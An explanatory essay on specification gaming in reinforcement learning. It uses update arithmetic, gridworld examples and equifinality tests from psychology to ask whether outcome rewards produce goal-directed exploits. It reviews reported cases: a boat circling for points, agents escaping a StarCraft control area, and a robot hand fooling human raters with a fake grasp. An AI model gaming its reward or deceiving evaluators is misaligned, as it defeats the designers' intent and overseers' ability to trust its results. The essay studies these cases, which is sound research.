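# Specification Gaming as Evidence That Outcome Rewards Favour Unforeseen Routes

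## Outcome rewards, specification gaming and the two readings of it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system acts, a program scores what happened, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The method is appealing mostly because nobody has to show the system what to do, but for the same reason the system sometimes raises its score in ways the designers never had in mind. Researchers call this specification gaming, and they disagree about how much it reveals about training by reward in general.

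OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

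In the boat example, the *policy* is the trained system, seen as a rule that gives each possible steering move a probability in each situation. A *rollout* is one complete game sampled from the policy, and its *route* is the sequence of moves that leads to its result. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends on the result of a rollout and not on the steps that led to it. A *loophole* is a gap between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. The loophole in CoastRunners is that the boat earns points for targets whether or not it ever finishes. An *exploit* is a particular behaviour that earns reward through the loophole, such as circling in the lagoon. One loophole can allow many exploits. For example, the boat could have circled another cluster of reappearing targets elsewhere on the map just as well.

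### How training makes rewarded behaviour more likely

Policy gradient methods train a policy by repeating one cycle. They run the current policy to produce a batch of rollouts, and a scoring program gives each rollout a number. They then adjust the policy's parameters so that rollouts that scored above the average become a little more probable and those that scored below it become a little less probable. The updated policy produces the next batch.

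The arithmetic is clearest when a rollout is a single choice from a fixed set of options. Each option i has a preference score h_i, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j). A higher score means a higher probability, and only the differences between scores matter. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives how the scores change after one option is sampled and its reward observed. The sampled option's score changes by η(1 − p)A, where η is the step size, p is that option's probability and A is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average. Every other option's score moves in the opposite direction, in proportion to its own probability, and the changes sum to zero.

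That is the update after one sample. To get the expected update, average over which option happens to come up. Option i comes up with probability p_i and then gains (1 − p_i) times its own advantage. Whenever some other option j comes up, option i loses p_i times j's advantage. Advantages average out to zero across the policy, so most of the terms cancel, and what remains is short:

expected change in h_i = η · p_i · (r_i − r̄)

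Here r_i is the reward for option i, and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy, with each option's reward weighted by its probability. Apart from the step size, this is the gradient that *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024) gives for the same setting.

Suppose a boat can either race for 10 points or circle for 12. If it circles in one rollout out of a thousand, the average reward is 10.002, and the expected push towards circling is 0.001 × 1.998, or about 0.002 times the step size. If it circles in one rollout out of ten, the average is 10.2 and the push is 0.1 × 1.8, or 0.18 times the step size. The push is ninety times as strong, although circling still earns 12 points. An option with probability zero would get no push, however many points it could earn. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a behaviour can be so unlikely that a finite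 training run never samples it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained small language models for 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step, or 76,800 rollouts per run. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion per rollout would have less than one chance in ten thousand of appearing in such a run.

The formula has no term for how an option earned its reward, so a lap and a loop with the same score and the same probability get the same update.

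Real policies differ from the menu picture in one respect. They are neural networks that use the same parameters in every situation, so an update made in one situation changes behaviour in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must walk down a corridor to a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing useful in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the parameters are shared, the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it, and under the paper's conditions the bound on that probability shrinks exponentially. The result concerns suppression, but presumably shared parameters can also raise the probability of a behaviour that training has never sampled, if it resembles one that earned reward.

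The standard procedure for language models today is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* as a variant of an older method called PPO. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes GRPO as a dominant paradigm for training on rewards that a program can verify. PPO trains a separate value model to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that model and instead compares several answers to the same prompt (*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, 2026). A grader scores each answer, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

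After the division, a successful answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group succeed. Lyu and colleagues used groups of eight. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If six succeed, each gets about 0.54. A lone success on a hard problem therefore moves the policy more than four times as strongly as one of six successes on an easy problem, whether the lone success is a good solution or a trick that the grader wrongly rewarded. If all eight fail, no answer stands out and the group contributes nothing to the update.

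### Demonstrations and step rewards

Training on demonstrations instead scores a system on how closely its behaviour matches the steps it was shown. Clark and Amodei pointed out that nearly all human players try to complete the CoastRunners course, so a system that learned from recordings of them would try to complete it too. A detour into the lagoon would count as an error, however many points it earned. But imitation alone does not reward finding a better route than the demonstrators took.

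Developers who want such routes have instead moved towards rewarding outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained to reason, was rewarded by fixed rules that checked whether the final answer matched the reference, whether the code ran and whether the text kept to the required format. The model had no human-written chains of reasoning to copy. Apart from the format rule, this is close to a pure outcome reward, and it reinforces any reasoning that ends in a matching answer, even if the reasoning is unsound.

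Designers can also add rewards for individual steps toward the goal, which is called reward shaping. The true measure of a task is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and Booth, Knox and colleagues note that such a sparse signal can be hard to learn from. Experts often replace it with a denser reward designed by ad hoc trial and error.

CoastRunners is an awkward main example for an argument about outcome rewards, because its score looks much like shaping. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, classifies it that way: the points for targets were rewards on the way to finishing, and they changed which behaviour was optimal. Shaping avoids this if it is potential-based. Such a scheme assigns each position a level of progress and rewards only the change in level, so a boat that leaves a spot and returns to it gains nothing overall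 (ignoring any discounting of later rewards). The CoastRunners targets gave points again on every pass. Relative to the race, then, the boat was rewarded for intermediate steps. The example still bears on outcome rewards because the score ignored how the boat reached each target, including whether it was on fire.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 paper by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, recreates the problem with a boat on a small grid with a track around it. In training, the agent earned 3 points each time the boat entered an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. This score is a *proxy reward*, because it stands in for what the designers wanted. They measured what they wanted with a second score, the *intended reward*, which was hidden from the agent and counted how far the boat had travelled clockwise around the track, minus any travel the other way. Two standard learning algorithms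 of the time, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to step back and forth over an arrow tile and made no progress around the track.

In this version, stepping back and forth earns the same number of points as driving laps. The reward did not favour the exploit over the intended behaviour, so something else must have led the agent to it. Perhaps a two-move shuffle is easier to find by chance, and to retain, than a full lap. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat's loop outscored the normal way of completing the course.

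### What counts as specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, gathered scattered anecdotes of this kind into a list in 2018. Her post introducing it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, defines gaming as producing a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. She concedes that the category is somewhat vague and limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues, written when the list had grown to around 60 examples, keeps the core of this definition. When the objective is a training reward, people usually call this *reward hacking*.

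The definition excludes plain failure. A boat that runs into a wall and stays there has a low score and has not finished the race, and more training might help it. The boat in the lagoon had learned to score well, which was the only measure that training used, and more of the same training would have made it better at circling. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm.

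Gaming is much harder to separate from a solution that is surprising but welcome. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it with Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in its second game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways of meeting the stated objective. They place the two on a spectrum and admit that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Leike and colleagues make a similar concession when they ask how an agent in their grid is to know that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to collect points than driving round the track. The difference lies in what the designer wanted, which is not part of the reward. Move 37 is therefore as relevant as the flipped block to the question of whether training by reward reaches unforeseen routes, even though a list of gaming examples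 leaves it out because people liked it.

Specification gaming is also distinct from learning the wrong goal under a correct reward. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin in a platform game, but it in effect learned to reach the end of the level. The reward matched exactly what the designers wanted. The mismatch was in what the agent had learned, and it would show only in levels where the coin was not at the end. In the boat example, the mismatch was in the score from the start, and anyone who watched a rollout could see it.

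### The two readings

On the *search reading*, a process that rewards outcomes should produce cases like the boat. Training samples routes and keeps the ones that score, whether or not the designer had them in mind. Exploits surprise people because training tries routes that people did not think to check. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues say that, from the standpoint of algorithm design, a gaming agent has found a novel way to achieve the specified objective. They add that a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. If the search reading is right, blocking one exploit should lead training to another, and there should be signs of equifinality, which is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes.

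The word "search" covers two claims here that people confuse. *Search by training* is the process just described, in which many sampled rollouts and updates can arrive at a route that was not there at the beginning. *Search by the policy* would mean that the trained system itself looks for a way to an outcome within a single attempt, with no further training. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) described the boat as willing to keep setting itself on fire "as long as it obtained its goal", the high score, and saw no difference between it and a language model optimising a confusing reward. This describes a system with an aim. But someone could accept that the boat's route to the lagoon was found through search by training and still regard the finished boat as a set of steering habits, which circles because circling was rewarded.

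The *nearby-loophole reading* starts from the factor p_i in the update formula. Lyu and colleagues state the premise that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the grader rewards it. Their graders are language models that mark mathematics answers, and some of them accept a lone opening brace as a correct solution. A policy that occasionally emits a brace is rewarded for it, emits it more often, and is then rewarded more often. On this reading, training amplifies something the policy was already doing, or almost doing, without any search for a way to the outcome. The designers are surprised because they never looked through the policy's rare outputs. The deciding factor is *propensity*, how often the policy produces a given exploit before reward training begins. Samples from the starting policy should then show in advance which exploits will take over, and an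 exploit with negligible propensity should stay undiscovered however large its reward.

Both sides can accept the formula, but they disagree about how far a long series of small updates can move a policy from where it started, and about what kind of system results. The boat's behaviour is consistent with either account. A boat that steers more or less at random will hit a target now and then, and lingering near three targets that keep reappearing close together would bring more reward, so the loop could have grown out of an early accident. But circling with the right timing takes a long, coordinated sequence of moves, and it seems unlikely that any early rollout contained all of it. Clark and Amodei reported the finished behaviour and its score, but not how often the untrained boat entered the lagoon.

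## What reaching the same end by different routes would show

A recording of the boat in the lagoon cannot settle whether the finished policy was directed at scoring points or had only learned to steer in circles. It would help to know what the boat did when circling no longer worked. If someone had walled off the lagoon, or started the game on the far side of the map, and the same policy had found another way to score without further training, it would look much more like a system directed at an end. Biologists and psychologists relied on the same intuition long before anyone trained a computer to play games, and they learned that it has to be made much more precise.

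### Sea urchins, iron filings and Romeo

Experiments on embryos made equifinality a famous problem. The German biologist Hans Driesch found that a normal sea urchin could develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two fused eggs. He thought no physical process could do this, and concluded that a soul-like factor must guide development with foresight of the finished animal.

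In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) accepted the observation but rejected the soul as its explanation. He defined equifinality as reaching the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways. In a closed system, the final state depends on the initial conditions. If chemicals react in a sealed vessel, for example, different starting amounts give different final amounts. A living thing is an open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings, and von Bertalanffy argued that any open system that settles into a steady state must show equifinality.

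Von Bertalanffy's example of animal growth shows why equifinality needs no foresight. Let an animal of length l build up tissue at a constant rate E and break it down at a rate k·l, so that its length changes at the rate E − k·l. An animal shorter than E/k grows, and one longer than E/k would shrink, so every starting length leads to the same final length. Rewriting the equation so that the present length depends on the final length makes the future seem to determine the present, but it adds no information, because the final length is just E/k, the point at which the two processes balance. Von Bertalanffy therefore distinguished equifinality from "true finality or purposiveness", in which foresight of a goal determines what happens now. People once hoped that equifinality would at least distinguish organisms from machines, but according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, a short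 dictionary entry, computer models have blurred that distinction too.

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, William James (1918) looked for the mark of a mind in how something responds to an obstacle. Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, much as Romeo moves toward Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever, whereas Romeo climbs a wall or goes round it. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, while the path can vary indefinitely. He made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog under water. Bubbles that rise into an upturned jar stay at the top, although a short dip to the rim would free them, while a frog swims back down and finds its way out under the rim.

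James also reported a case that is much harder to interpret. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead. The physiologist Pflüger and the writer Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would not do this, since pulling the trigger of an empty gun barrel does not fire the other barrel. James quoted the argument without endorsing it, and it fails if the spinal cord contains a second reflex that moves the left leg whenever the irritation continues. From outside, a backup reflex looks just like choosing another means to the same end, and a trained policy could have backup reflexes too.

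James did not explain how a future end could govern present action. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, offered a mechanism. A control system senses some quantity, compares it with an internal reference value and acts to reduce the difference. Powers held that a living thing's reference value is what people call its purpose. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, applied the theory to Romeo, who controls his distance from Juliet.

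Suppose a room has a reference temperature of 20 degrees, and its heater adds 100 degrees of warming for every degree the room falls short. If the room would be at 5 degrees without heating, it settles at 19.85, with the heater adding 14.85. If it would be at −5, it settles at 19.75, with the heater adding 24.75. A ten-degree change in the weather therefore changes the heater's contribution by 9.9 degrees and the room's temperature by only 0.1. The system reaches nearly the same end by varying the means, and every cause comes before its effect.

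### Why a marble passes too

Nobody thinks a marble wants to be at the bottom of a bowl, even though it ends up there wherever inside the bowl it is released and whichever path it takes.

Philosophers of biology, above all Ernest Nagel, asked for two properties that sound stronger. In Nagel's version, as Bedau presents it in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, a system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal state along alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, the system can adjust to events that threaten to keep it from the goal. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. Its behaviour is plastic because it can find its target ship whether a crew launches it from the south or the west. Its behaviour is persistent because, if the sounds of passing whales pull it off course,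 it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses the same two properties and holds that goal-directedness does not require intentionality.

But the marble has both properties. If someone flicks it up the side of the bowl, it rolls back down. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and considers several ways to repair the definition. One repair requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature meets that condition. Another requires two independent forces that restore the goal state, but a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has those. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well rules out a system that Bedau does count as goal-directed, the one that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 percent water. Kidneys remove water and muscles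 release it, but each responds only to the concentration in the blood, not to the other.

According to Lee and McShea, Nagel thought the marble lacks an internal mechanism whose parts respond to each other. A later version of that idea requires the balance between disturbance and correction to depend on how the system is put together, as with the governor on a steam engine. Bedau replies that the marble would no longer return if the bowl were smashed, so its balance also depends on how the system is put together. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

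Lee and McShea put off defining goal-directedness and instead measure persistence and plasticity. Their persistence score is how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Their plasticity score compares the length of the system's path with that of a direct line as the starting distance grows. They applied both scores to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and found that the two properties seem partly independent. They also say that a score alone is not enough to decide whether a system deserves to be called goal-directed.

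For trained policies, it seems right to keep treating purpose as a matter of degree, and James's obstacle is a more informative test than either score. If we stand a card upright in the bowl between the marble and the bottom, the marble comes to rest against it, as James's filings do. The marble can recover from any push, but unlike James's frog, it cannot go uphill first to come down somewhere else. Marken also holds that moving towards a goal is not enough to show purpose, and that the way to test for it is to put an obstacle in the path.

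### Telling a goal from a habit

An animal that has taken a detour often enough can take it out of habit. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an online essay, quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning to explain how psychologists who study learning distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. Goal-directed behaviour depends on knowing what the goal is worth and which actions lead to it, while a habit is a pattern that a familiar stimulus triggers more or less automatically.

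A rat that turns left at a maze junction and finds food may turn because it expects food there, or because the junction triggers a left turn. In either case it would behave the same way on every ordinary run, so an experimenter has to change something and watch what the rat does before it has time to relearn.

The experimenter can block the left passage. A rat with nothing but the habit will push at the barrier or wander about, while a rat that knows the layout will take another passage to the food. The experimenter can also start the rat from the opposite end, where turning left leads away from the food. A third test, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, leaves the maze unchanged but makes the food unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand or by making it ill after it eats the same food somewhere else. A rat that was going for the food should now hesitate, while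 a rat acting from habit should turn left as before, because the junction looks the same. The experimenter keeps food out of the maze during this test, because a rat that found the devalued food there could learn on the spot that the trip is no longer worthwhile.

Devaluing the food can reveal habits that blocked passages and strange starting points miss. A rat with a separate habit for each junction and barrier could cope with many of those changes, but none of its habits would take account of the food's present value. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama similarly require an action to end in a way that fits its goal, whether by recognising success, continuing the effort or giving up coherently. Their theory concerns organisms that maintain themselves, unlike a boat in a video game, but the requirement works as a test without the theory.

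Some experimenters have now applied these tests to trained policies. Training must stop before the test begins, or the policy may simply learn a new route during it. The obstacle must also be unlike those in training. A policy that trained in mazes with randomly placed barriers may have a ready response to each barrier, so we would learn little from its success in another such maze.

Devaluation is harder still, because a policy usually has no access to the reward function. If the designers of the boat game had set the value of every target to zero after training, the boat's observations might not have changed, in which case it would have kept circling whether it was pursuing points or acting from habit. So the change must appear in something the policy observes and can interpret. With a language model, an experimenter can write in the prompt that a certain result no longer counts. The experimenter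 must also devalue the right thing, because a boat pursuing the targets themselves would keep hitting them even if they were worth no points.

Behavioural tests cannot directly show how a policy picks its actions. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* recounts an example in which two tic-tac-toe players play identically, although one looks ahead to find the best move and the other reads its move from an enormous table. The measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* has the same limit. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese on 80 percent of trials scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that picks a direction at random scores zero. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the mouse's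 actions, so a mouse that plans and a mouse with a perfectly learned habit would get the same score in the same grid.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes behaviour from mechanism using the example of a maze-solver that may either follow good rules of thumb or run a genuine search. A commenter on the essay objects that the two would behave alike only in the mazes that someone had tried. That seems right, and it is the best reason for testing in unfamiliar situations, though such tests may not give a clear answer. One commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* sees a smooth spectrum between habit and goal, and counts even a fixed rule of keeping one hand on the maze wall as somewhat goal-directed.

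### Where the variety of routes appears

In machine learning, "the system found another way" can describe three quite different events.

One is variety across training runs. If the boat is trained ten times from random starting points, it may end in the lagoon every time, or in ten different loops with similar scores. In either case, the training procedure reaches a high score from different starts or by different routes, but each trained boat may be able to follow only one loop. Training can reach high scores in these ways without foresight. If one of two options earns more reward, the expected update favours it from any starting mixture of the two, much as the animal grows towards E/k from any starting length.

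Different routes can also appear during one training run. If the designers notice the lagoon, remove its targets and carry on training, the score may drop and then recover as the boat learns to circle somewhere else. This would be good evidence that training searches for routes, because it found a new one after the old one closed. It would provide little evidence about the boat itself at either point. If the designers removed the second set of targets too, the boat might keep circling in empty water until thousands more rollouts had changed it.

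Finally, a single trained policy can reach the same result by different routes with its parameters frozen. Only this case is equifinality of the policy, and it is the behaviour James described in the frog.

Even within one policy, a variety of routes does not show that the policy adapts its route to circumstances. A policy that goes left half the time and right half the time, whatever it observes, has two routes to the same end, but if someone blocks the left one, it arrives only half the time. A policy that chooses its route according to what is open still arrives nearly every time. Counting routes in ordinary conditions would not distinguish these two policies, so the test should measure how often a policy still arrives after a route is blocked.

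### The argument in four premises

The case for reading specification gaming as a search for any route to the outcome goes roughly as follows.

1. An outcome reward does not penalise departure from a route that someone has shown the system.
2. Learners have reached high reward by routes that nobody showed them or expected.
3. The best explanation of this is a search directed at the outcome.
4. That search leaves an outcome-directed disposition in the trained policy.

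If all four hold, a system trained on outcomes should tend to look for other routes when its usual one is blocked, including routes its designers would object to.

The second premise is an observation, but its two halves are not equally strong evidence. The training data establishes that nobody showed the route, whereas whether anyone expected it depends partly on how hard the designers had thought. Someone who spent an afternoon trying to break the scoring might not have been surprised by a loop past some reappearing targets.

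The third premise is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how much better it explains the evidence than its rivals do. The obvious rival is the nearby-loophole reading. Variety across runs or during a run supports the premise only if "search" means search by training.

Only the fourth premise is left to support the step from the process to its product. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, probably gives the most careful support for it, though he writes about agency in general and not gaming. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while an image classifier trained on labelled pictures is not. Unlike the classifier's outputs, a game-playing system's outputs affect the inputs it receives next, and to score well it must learn moves that bring no immediate reward but lead to states from which it can get more later.

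Butlin's example is Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each state. Suppose action A gives no reward but leads to a second state, where action B gives 10 points. The first time the system takes B, its estimate for B goes up. The next time it takes A, it reaches a state with a high estimate, which raises the estimate for A. The updates move back one step at a time in this way, until the system chooses A over an alternative with a larger immediate reward. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour because the system comes to select outputs for their contribution to later reward.

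This establishes that the policy's steps fit together, and that they do so because they led to reward during training. But a system that stores its estimates in a table acts by choosing the action with the largest number for its current state, without predicting where that action leads. If the 10 points become worthless, it will keep choosing A and then B until further training corrects the table. By the devaluation test, that is a habit, although a far-sighted one. A habit of this kind may be enough for Butlin's purpose, which was to describe the minimum that makes something an agent. The fourth premise requires more if it is to support the prediction that the policy will find a route it has never practised.

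### Six paths across a grid

The first premise looks the safest of the four because, as Butlin notes, a reward does not specify the correct output. But people tend to take "does not penalise departure" to mean "encourages departure", and a small example shows how much the two differ.

In a three-by-three grid, the shortest way from the top left square to the bottom right takes two moves right and two moves down, in any order, which makes six paths. Every path earns 1 point on arrival. The starting policy learned from demonstrations of one of these paths, and it takes that path 95 percent of the time and each of the other five 1 percent of the time.

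Every path earns a reward of 1, so the average is also 1. The expected update depends on the difference between a path's reward and the average, so it is zero for all six paths. After a million updates, the policy would still take the demonstrated path 95 percent of the time. GRPO would not change this, because a group of equal rewards produces no update. A procedure that does not subtract the average would shift the scores a little after each rollout, but those shifts cancel in expectation, so the reward would still not push the policy towards the other five paths.

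In a real task, the reward may even favour the demonstration. If the policy completes the unfamiliar paths only nine times in ten, they earn 0.9 on average. The overall average then drops to 0.995, so training reinforces the demonstrated path even though the reward doesn't depend on which path the policy takes.

Now add a seventh path with a loophole. It crosses the arrival sensor twice and earns 2 points. Let the policy take it once in a thousand rollouts, which leaves 94.9 percent for the demonstrated path. The average reward rises to 1.001, and the expected changes in the preference scores are no longer zero:

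| Path | Starting probability | Reward | Expected change in score, per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 94.9% | 1 | −0.00095 |
| Each of the other five | 1% | 1 | −0.00001 |
| Seventh | 0.1% | 2 | +0.00100 |

The numbers are tiny, but they keep the same sign at every update. With a step size of 1, the seventh path reaches half of all rollouts after roughly 550 updates, and nearly half of that time goes on getting from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. Had it started at one in 100,000, the same takeover would need about 55,000 updates. Raising its advantage from 1 point to 100 would bring that back down to about 550. In this simple model, then, a rarer exploit can take over as fast as a common one if its reward is larger in proportion. (The calculation uses average updates, so it ignores the chance that a real run never samples the path.)

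By the time the seventh path accounts for half the rollouts, the demonstrated path has fallen to about a quarter, and each of the other five has risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent, even though they still receive exactly the same reward as the demonstrated path. The score of each of these six paths falls in proportion to its own probability, so the demonstrated path's score falls fastest and the rarer paths gain on it. This spread is a side effect of the seventh path's higher reward, and it fades as that path takes over completely. An observer who saw the policy leaving the demonstrated route in more and more directions might well mistake it for exploration.

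So indifference alone gives no reason to expect unforeseen routes. The first premise only says that the reward puts nothing in the way.

Developers who train language models with outcome rewards often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If that policy learned from demonstrations, the penalty in effect discourages departures from them. The usual form subtracts from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The policy that best balances reward and penalty gives each path a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the path's reward.

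With six equal paths, that factor is the same for all of them, and the best policy is the starting one. With the seventh path available, the result depends heavily on β. The seventh path ends at about 0.3 percent of rollouts at β = 1 and about 96 percent at β = 0.1, and it reaches half near β = 0.145. If it had started at one in 100,000, a hundred times rarer, the halfway point would be near 0.087, only about 40 percent lower. A penalty strong enough to hold back a fairly common exploit therefore holds back a very rare one too, but a moderately weaker penalty may stop neither. The penalty would hold back the seventh path just as much if it earned its 2 points by being a better way across the grid instead of by cheating.

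## What the classic cases show, and how they were selected

The second premise in the argument for the search reading is that learners have reached high reward by routes nobody showed them or expected. People usually defend it with a handful of stories, and the stories hold up. But "unforeseen" can mean three things, and people often treat a story that establishes one of them as if it established all three.

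A route is *not demonstrated* if the training data contains no example of it. It is *not anticipated* if the designers did not think of it. It is *hard to reach* if the starting policy is very unlikely to produce it, so that training has to build up other behaviour first or find the route by extreme luck. Whether anyone anticipated a route is a fact about the designers, and a policy may need only one random action to find an exploit that surprises everyone. Only the difficulty of reaching a route is therefore evidence of how far training can move a policy.

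The six cases below date from 2019 or earlier. None of the learners copied demonstrations, so nobody had shown them either the exploit or the intended behaviour. Nobody anticipated the exploits either, since the researchers reported being surprised by them. The remaining question is how far each exploit was from what the learner did at the start.

### Six exploits and how far away they were

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player for a scene from the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The player's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. It practised inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game from 10,000 rollouts of random play. A small controller with 1,088 parameters chose the moves. They trained it with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries many slightly different controllers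 and shifts towards the ones that score best.

In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish, which cannot happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the simulation's hidden state, in effect the game's memory. They did not report how many attempts it took to find them.

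They also reported the effect of varying the imitation's randomness, which they call its temperature. At the lowest setting, the monsters did not shoot, whatever the player did. A controller trained there survived an average of 2,086 steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of a player that moved at random. Training did not have to find an exploit to produce this gap between the proxy score and the real one, because every policy already benefited from the fault. Training also had almost no differences in score to select on, much as in the grid with six equal paths, so the controller unsurprisingly learned nothing useful. At a higher temperature, the average score in the imitation fell to 918, but the same training produced a controller that lasted 1,092 steps in the real game.

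A StarCraft II exploit was probably not much harder to find by chance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, includes an account by the researcher Jakob Foerster of early attempts to train agents to fight small battles. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the experiment controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over their army and fought rather well. Rewards rose, which the team took as a sign that the agents were learning to fight. The team had added no rewards for intermediate steps, so this is a cleaner example of an outcome reward than CoastRunners. Units that move at random will sometimes cross the boundary, which is much easier than coordinating an attack.

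Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, to train a simulated cyclist to stay upright while riding to a particular place. In an early version, the cyclist was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away from it, and it rode in circles near the starting point.

If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 60 metres back. If the penalty for retreating equalled the reward for advancing, the net reward for a lap would be zero. Without that penalty, the cyclist is rewarded for 60 metres of progress on every lap. A bicycle that stays upright with its handlebars turned slightly to one side rides in a circle, so the cyclist may well have been circling before it could steer anywhere.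 The hard part was balancing, which the intended task also required.

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Human evaluators watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

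*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in detail but leaves out the hand. Its simulated robots were trained with a policy gradient algorithm called TRPO. Evaluators compared clips lasting one to two seconds, and on these tasks a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. If the hand's training was similar, evaluators were judging random movements at the start. A hand moving at random will sometimes pass in front of the object, and in so short a clip a moment's alignment could be enough to win the comparison. A real grasp requires the fingers to close around the object in the right place. My guess is that the fake grasp appeared long before the real one, but nobody published a count of what the early clips contained.

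The flipped Lego block comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). A simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and stack it on another. It earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. Unusually, the designers recorded their expectation, writing in their list of rewards that the brick could be at that height only if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured its height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the 0.25 grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

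The algorithm was a variant of DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their future reward, and adds random noise to the actions so the arm tries new things. An arm that earns reward for keeping its fingers near a brick will bump the brick often, and some bumps could tip it over. Flipping the brick was therefore probably a small change from reaching for it, though perhaps a large one from the movements of an untrained arm. Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence and do not say how often it happened. In the same sentence, they describe an arm that held the brick without stacking it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

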